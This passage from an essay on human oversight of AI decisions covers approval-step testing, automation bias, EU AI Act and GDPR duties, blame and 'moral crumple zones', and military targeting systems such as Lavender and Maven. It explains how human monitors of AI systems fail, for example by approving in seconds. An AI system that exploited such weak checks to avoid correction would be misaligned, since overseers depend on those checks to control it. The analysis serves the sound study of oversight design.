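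Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is more negative than the one from 2024, but the intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

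Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so more than 90% of them can't show whether the person should have been deciding.

Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. These findings don't show that either feature caused the better results, because experiments with these features may have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, in what they call a sanity check.

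### When to redesign the step and when to remove it

A poor result can have several causes, and most of them call for a redesign.

| What the test finds | What to change |
| --- | --- |
| People catch errors unaided but miss them after seeing the machine's answer | Have them judge first, or separately from the machine |
| People miss errors because the evidence isn't on the screen | Show the evidence |
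| People can tell bad proposals from sound ones but reject too few or too many | Change the instructions on when to reject |
| People catch errors early in a shift but not late | Send fewer requests, or add breaks |
| People do better alone than with the machine | Remove the recommendation and keep the person |
| The machine does better alone, even after a redesign and on the costliest cases | Remove the approval |

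The second row is easy to overlook because low sensitivity looks like a fault in the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) can help prevent this mistake because it separates whether the signs of a problem are available to the person in time from whether the person can detect them. An evaluator can tell these apart by giving some reviewers a page with all the relevant facts. If they then catch the errors, the screen should be improved.

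Separate judgement, the remedy in the first row, can reduce accuracy when the AI is wrong, even if it raises accuracy on average. In Berger's datasets, letting a second person settle disagreements between the first person and the AI raised overall accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points over ordinary advice. When the AI was wrong, however, accuracy was about 12 points lower than with ordinary advice. The overall result was still better because the AI was right 77% of the time. An organisation that keeps people mainly to stop rare, disastrous mistakes should therefore check how separate judgement performs when the AI is wrong before adopting it.

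Before removing an approval step, the organisation needs good evidence that it achieves too little. A reviewer who catches none of 50 planted errors might still have a true catch rate of up to about 6%. If 50 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong, that reviewer could catch up to three, and the organisation has to decide whether this is worth 12.5 hours of review and the sound proposals lost in the process. The test should also include unusual conditions, such as an ice storm. If reviewers often improve on the machine's mistakes, as physicians did in the sepsis experiment, low agreement with the machine is no reason to remove them.

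For actions that people can easily undo, the organisation can test the person's choice directly by removing it. The grid program could run a random half of its small voltage adjustments without approval for a month, while engineers compare the harm caused by each half. For irreversible actions, a simulator is the only safe place to run this test.

Removing the approval also removes some of the practice that keeps people able to take over. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, which used assumed costs, an organisation with a very good checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked. Because it had stopped keeping its staff in practice, it caught only 21.5% when the checker first failed, compared with 75.0% for an organisation with a weaker checker. Some industries already guard against this problem. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or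 five 12-hour shifts every three months to stay on active duty. One who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning.

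## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

Unlike the shift rule for reactor operators, which regulates only the person, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates the machine. Anyone who sells a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it. High-risk systems include safety components of products such as lifts, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and border control. The grid's planning program would be high-risk if it counts as a safety component in running the electricity supply.

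### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the oversight rule updated to July 2026, lists five abilities that overseers must have, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The table compares these abilities with the designs for the grid.

| Overseers must be able to | What would help on the grid | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
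| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Simulator sessions with bad plans, and a summary of why the program discarded plans | The operator has no time for orientation |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The same simulator sessions | The operator is aware of the bias and still follows a bad plan |
| Interpret the output correctly | A table of the plans' effects and the condition each depends on | The figures come from an outdated map |
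| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A field for the operator's own plan | Nobody can undo the step |
| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button combined with a holding action | The line trips while everything is on hold |

The law requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it doesn't set a minimum review time or a share of errors that they must catch. A company would struggle to show effective oversight if its operators had 180 seconds for a choice that takes at least 200 seconds, not counting the time to read the plans.

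Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a veto rule could comply. A strict option set is harder to defend, because overseers must be able to disregard the output in any particular situation. An operator who can reject all the plans and work the breakers by hand can do this, but a player who can only click on the tiles that an AI leaves open cannot.

According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the Act seems to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. The paper finds a mismatch, because the provider, the company that supplies the system, must make awareness of the bias possible, while the bias arises at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The grid program's supplier can explain the bias in a manual, but the control room sets the length of shifts and the number of requests each operator answers.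 Deployers do have a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary skills.

Awareness alone may also achieve little, since it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment. The duty is hard to enforce too. To prove bias, an authority needs to know what an unbiased person would have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. The paper proposes that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research on how people use AI.

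### Two people for each match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a camera image with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

If two reviewers each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, both will confirm only 4% if they judge independently, but 20% if the second always agrees with the first. The law's word "separately" suggests that the second reviewer shouldn't just endorse the first one's verdict, but the article doesn't expressly require the deployer to hide that verdict. Hiding it would be a sensible precaution, given how the Patriot units' reports may have reinforced one another in 2003. Even then, a blurred image could mislead both reviewers.

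The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### When the duties begin

As of October 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports, it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The official text from the Council of the EU (2026) explains that standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. It gives these dates:

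| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
| --- | --- |
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under the laws in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market when the duties begin | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The third row covers a whole type and model. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of the grid program before December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after that date without meeting Article 14, except where the 2030 deadline for public authorities applies. Suppliers update software often, so how long this exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

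### Decisions about individual people

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

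Article 22 of the GDPR rarely matters for switching plans, but it matters for a bank or benefits office. It covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives such organisations a reason to put an employee at the end of the process. European data protection authorities have said in guidelines that the employee's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

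In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding about a loan. Involving an employee at the lender therefore doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22. The Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so it's worth checking the current version.

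The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which offers no legal interpretation, recommends treating a system as automated by default if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues:

- the reviewer has a means of intervening and overriding the system;
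- the reviewer has the information needed to evaluate its decisions;
- the reviewer is really free to override it;
- the reviewer's intentions fit the role, such as wanting the decisions to be fair.

The three-plan screen could satisfy the first two, but the others depend largely on the employer. In Poland, job counsellors could formally override a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Heavy workloads and poor training made this difficult, and some managers discouraged or prohibited it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were supposed to review the notices but had targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

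The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that was not, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers can therefore fail to protect the people affected even with enough time, a clear screen and a working override button.

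### Whether an oversight rule can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. In his view, people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Still, he argues, the promise of a human check makes it easier to justify flawed or controversial algorithms, and lets agencies and suppliers pass responsibility to frontline staff.

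*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the second objection. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, although the program's method was a trade secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and ruled that the score could not determine the sentence. It accepted the program partly because judges kept their discretion, but it did not require evidence that they could recognise a bad score.

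Green's argument depends only on the claim that legislators can't assume people will improve on a machine, and the pooled experiments on people and AI support that claim. His first objection is too strong if it means that people never improve on one, since the physicians in the sepsis experiment often did.

One reply, which Green himself proposes, is that the law can require an agency to show evidence that its planned human oversight works before it uses an algorithm. The agency would also have to justify using the algorithm, let the public review its case and get approval. The EDPS describes a related proposal by Johann Laux, under which organisations would publish the results of tests of their overseers, rotate people in supervisory roles and remain open to challenge in court.

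I think this reply's main strength is that it shifts the burden of proof. But a small agency may have too few cases for a precise test, and it would have to repeat the test as its reviewers tire or lose practice. If the reviewers fail, the agency must not conclude that the program can run alone. The EDPS warns against using oversight to excuse a defective system, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its suppliers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough.

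### The person nearest to the accident

When a supervised machine causes harm, the supervisor is usually the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the supervisor takes the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

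In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, investigators found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its safety drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

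The driver was at fault, which is consistent with Elish's idea. But Uber had assigned the driver to watch for hours a process that rarely needs help, a job Bainbridge considered close to impossible in 1983. An inquiry that examines only the driver's fault leaves that job unchanged for the next person.

Jovchevski and colleagues offer a way to separate the operator's responsibility from the employer's. Weak automation bias may be negligence by the operator, but they say that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may fall outside automation bias. If the grid operator runs a bad plan because the program used an old map, an investigator should ask whether the operator could have found out that the map was old in the time available. If not, the investigator should look at who maintained the map, who chose the filter and who decided how many alarms one operator handles.

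The expectation of blame also affects decisions. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system in case it turns out to be right. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. Under a veto rule, an operator may therefore expect more blame for visibly causing a blackout by stopping a good plan than for failing to stop a bad one. An employer that wants operators to use their veto has to protect those who stop a plan for a good reason and turn out to be wrong.

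### Meaningful human control

The debate about weapons has produced a more general test of responsibility, "meaningful human control". In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Governments have discussed the term at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it results from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Applied to machines, the conditions are:

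- tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation;
- tracing: its actions can be traced back to at least one person, in its design or use, who understood what it could do and their own responsibility for it.

On the grid, tracking fails if keeping the hospital supplied matters most but the program ranks plans only by the number of customers cut off. Tracing fails if the supplier and the control room each assume the other has checked the plans, and nobody understands how the filter works. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and approving every action doesn't guarantee that either condition is met. The F-16's automatic pull-up, for example, could meet both while its pilot is unconscious.

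### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

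The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Some operator-supervised defences, such as those against sudden missile attacks, are exempt. A program that only recommends targets for a person to choose would generally not need this review, however much the person depends on it.

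In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues still cited the Department's 2023 policy as the American rule on human oversight of force. The policy may have changed since, so anyone who has to comply should check the Department's current list of directives.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) calls for training people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is not legally binding.

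### Lavender

The claim that Israeli analysts reviewed Lavender's targets in seconds comes from a 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The article reported that the program had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. If both figures are right, the program marked as many as 3,700 people by mistake.

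The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a 2024 Washington Post report by Elizabeth Dwoskin, dispute the claim about seconds and point instead to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

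No published log settles the dispute. The accounts may also describe different steps, since somebody else could do a longer examination before or after a 20-second approval.

The two conditions for meaningful control are useful here because they don't depend only on how many seconds a review takes. Tracking depends on whether a man's being a civilian could change the outcome. Abraham reported that the program sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers because their communications resembled those of militants. If an analyst checked only whether the target was a man, being a rescue worker could not have saved him, so tracking would have failed. If analysts examined each case independently, as the military said they did, tracking might have succeeded.

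On both accounts, tracing leads to the commanders. An officer who accepts a 10% error rate and a brief check, understanding what they mean, has made a decision that investigators can trace. That officer may bear more responsibility than the analyst who approves a name. Tracing the decision to the officer makes it harder to blame the deaths on a computer's mistake or an analyst's carelessness, though it doesn't make the decision lawful or right.

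### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is an American program that combines data from many sensors and helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite Emelia Probasco's 2024 study of an Army corps that used it. With 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Kahn and colleagues also write that targeting became 100 times faster, but the number of staff fell by about the same factor, so the figure may describe the reduction in staff rather than an increase in speed.

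For the 2026 war with Iran, they rely on reporting by Katrina Manson. She reports that United States Central Command used Maven extensively, and that information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes. They write that such systems helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period.

These figures measure how fast information arrived and don't include the time anyone spent judging a target. If Maven gathers in five minutes what used to take five hours, a commander could use the time saved to examine each target more closely or to approve more of them. Suppose 20 people working 12 hours each handle 1,000 targets in a day. They have 240 hours in total, or a little over 14 minutes for all the work on each target. They would have less than four minutes each if they handled 4,000 targets. These numbers are invented, but an investigator could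 do the same calculation with the real ones.

Speed alone does not determine whether the tracking and tracing conditions are met. Tracking would depend on whether late information, such as a report of civilians entering a building, reached the commander in time to stop the strike. To assess tracing, the investigator would need to know who had approved the program's use and whether they understood its error rate.

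### A record of the decision

Better records could settle much of the dispute in both wars. Organisations often keep only a name, a time and the word "approved". The AI Act requires a little more for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match, but their names show only who confirmed the match.

Suppose two grid operators approve the northern plan on different days. The first opens the plans and approves the northern one five seconds later. The second studies the network for two minutes, presses "north" before seeing any plan, opens the status page for breaker 14 and reduces the current that the plan sends north. A log of approvals alone can't distinguish the two cases, so a useful record would also include what each operator did and when.

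| What to record | What an investigator could learn |
| --- | --- |
| The plans on the screen, and the rules that removed the others | Whether a good option was available |
| The time available, and how many other requests were waiting | Whether the operator had a real chance to judge |
| The operator's first view, before seeing the plans | Whether they had formed a judgement of their own |
| The evidence they opened, and any change they made | Whether they looked for reasons against the plan |
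| Whether the system carried out their decision | Whether their authority was real |
| Who set the filter, the deadline and the staffing | Who else shares responsibility |

A single record can't prove that a person exercised judgment. Stronger evidence comes from many decisions, including some with planted errors, which let an investigator see whether the person's answers change when the facts do. How often the person agrees with the machine isn't enough to show this. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed a program's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases, which could reflect either blind trust or a program that is usually right.

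Detailed records can also create another crumple zone if an employer uses them only to find the operator's mistake. The operator should have access to the record after an accident, including the rows about time and staffing. If the record shows that 14 other alarms were waiting and that the plan appeared 40 seconds before the line was due to trip, it is evidence about the people who designed the job.
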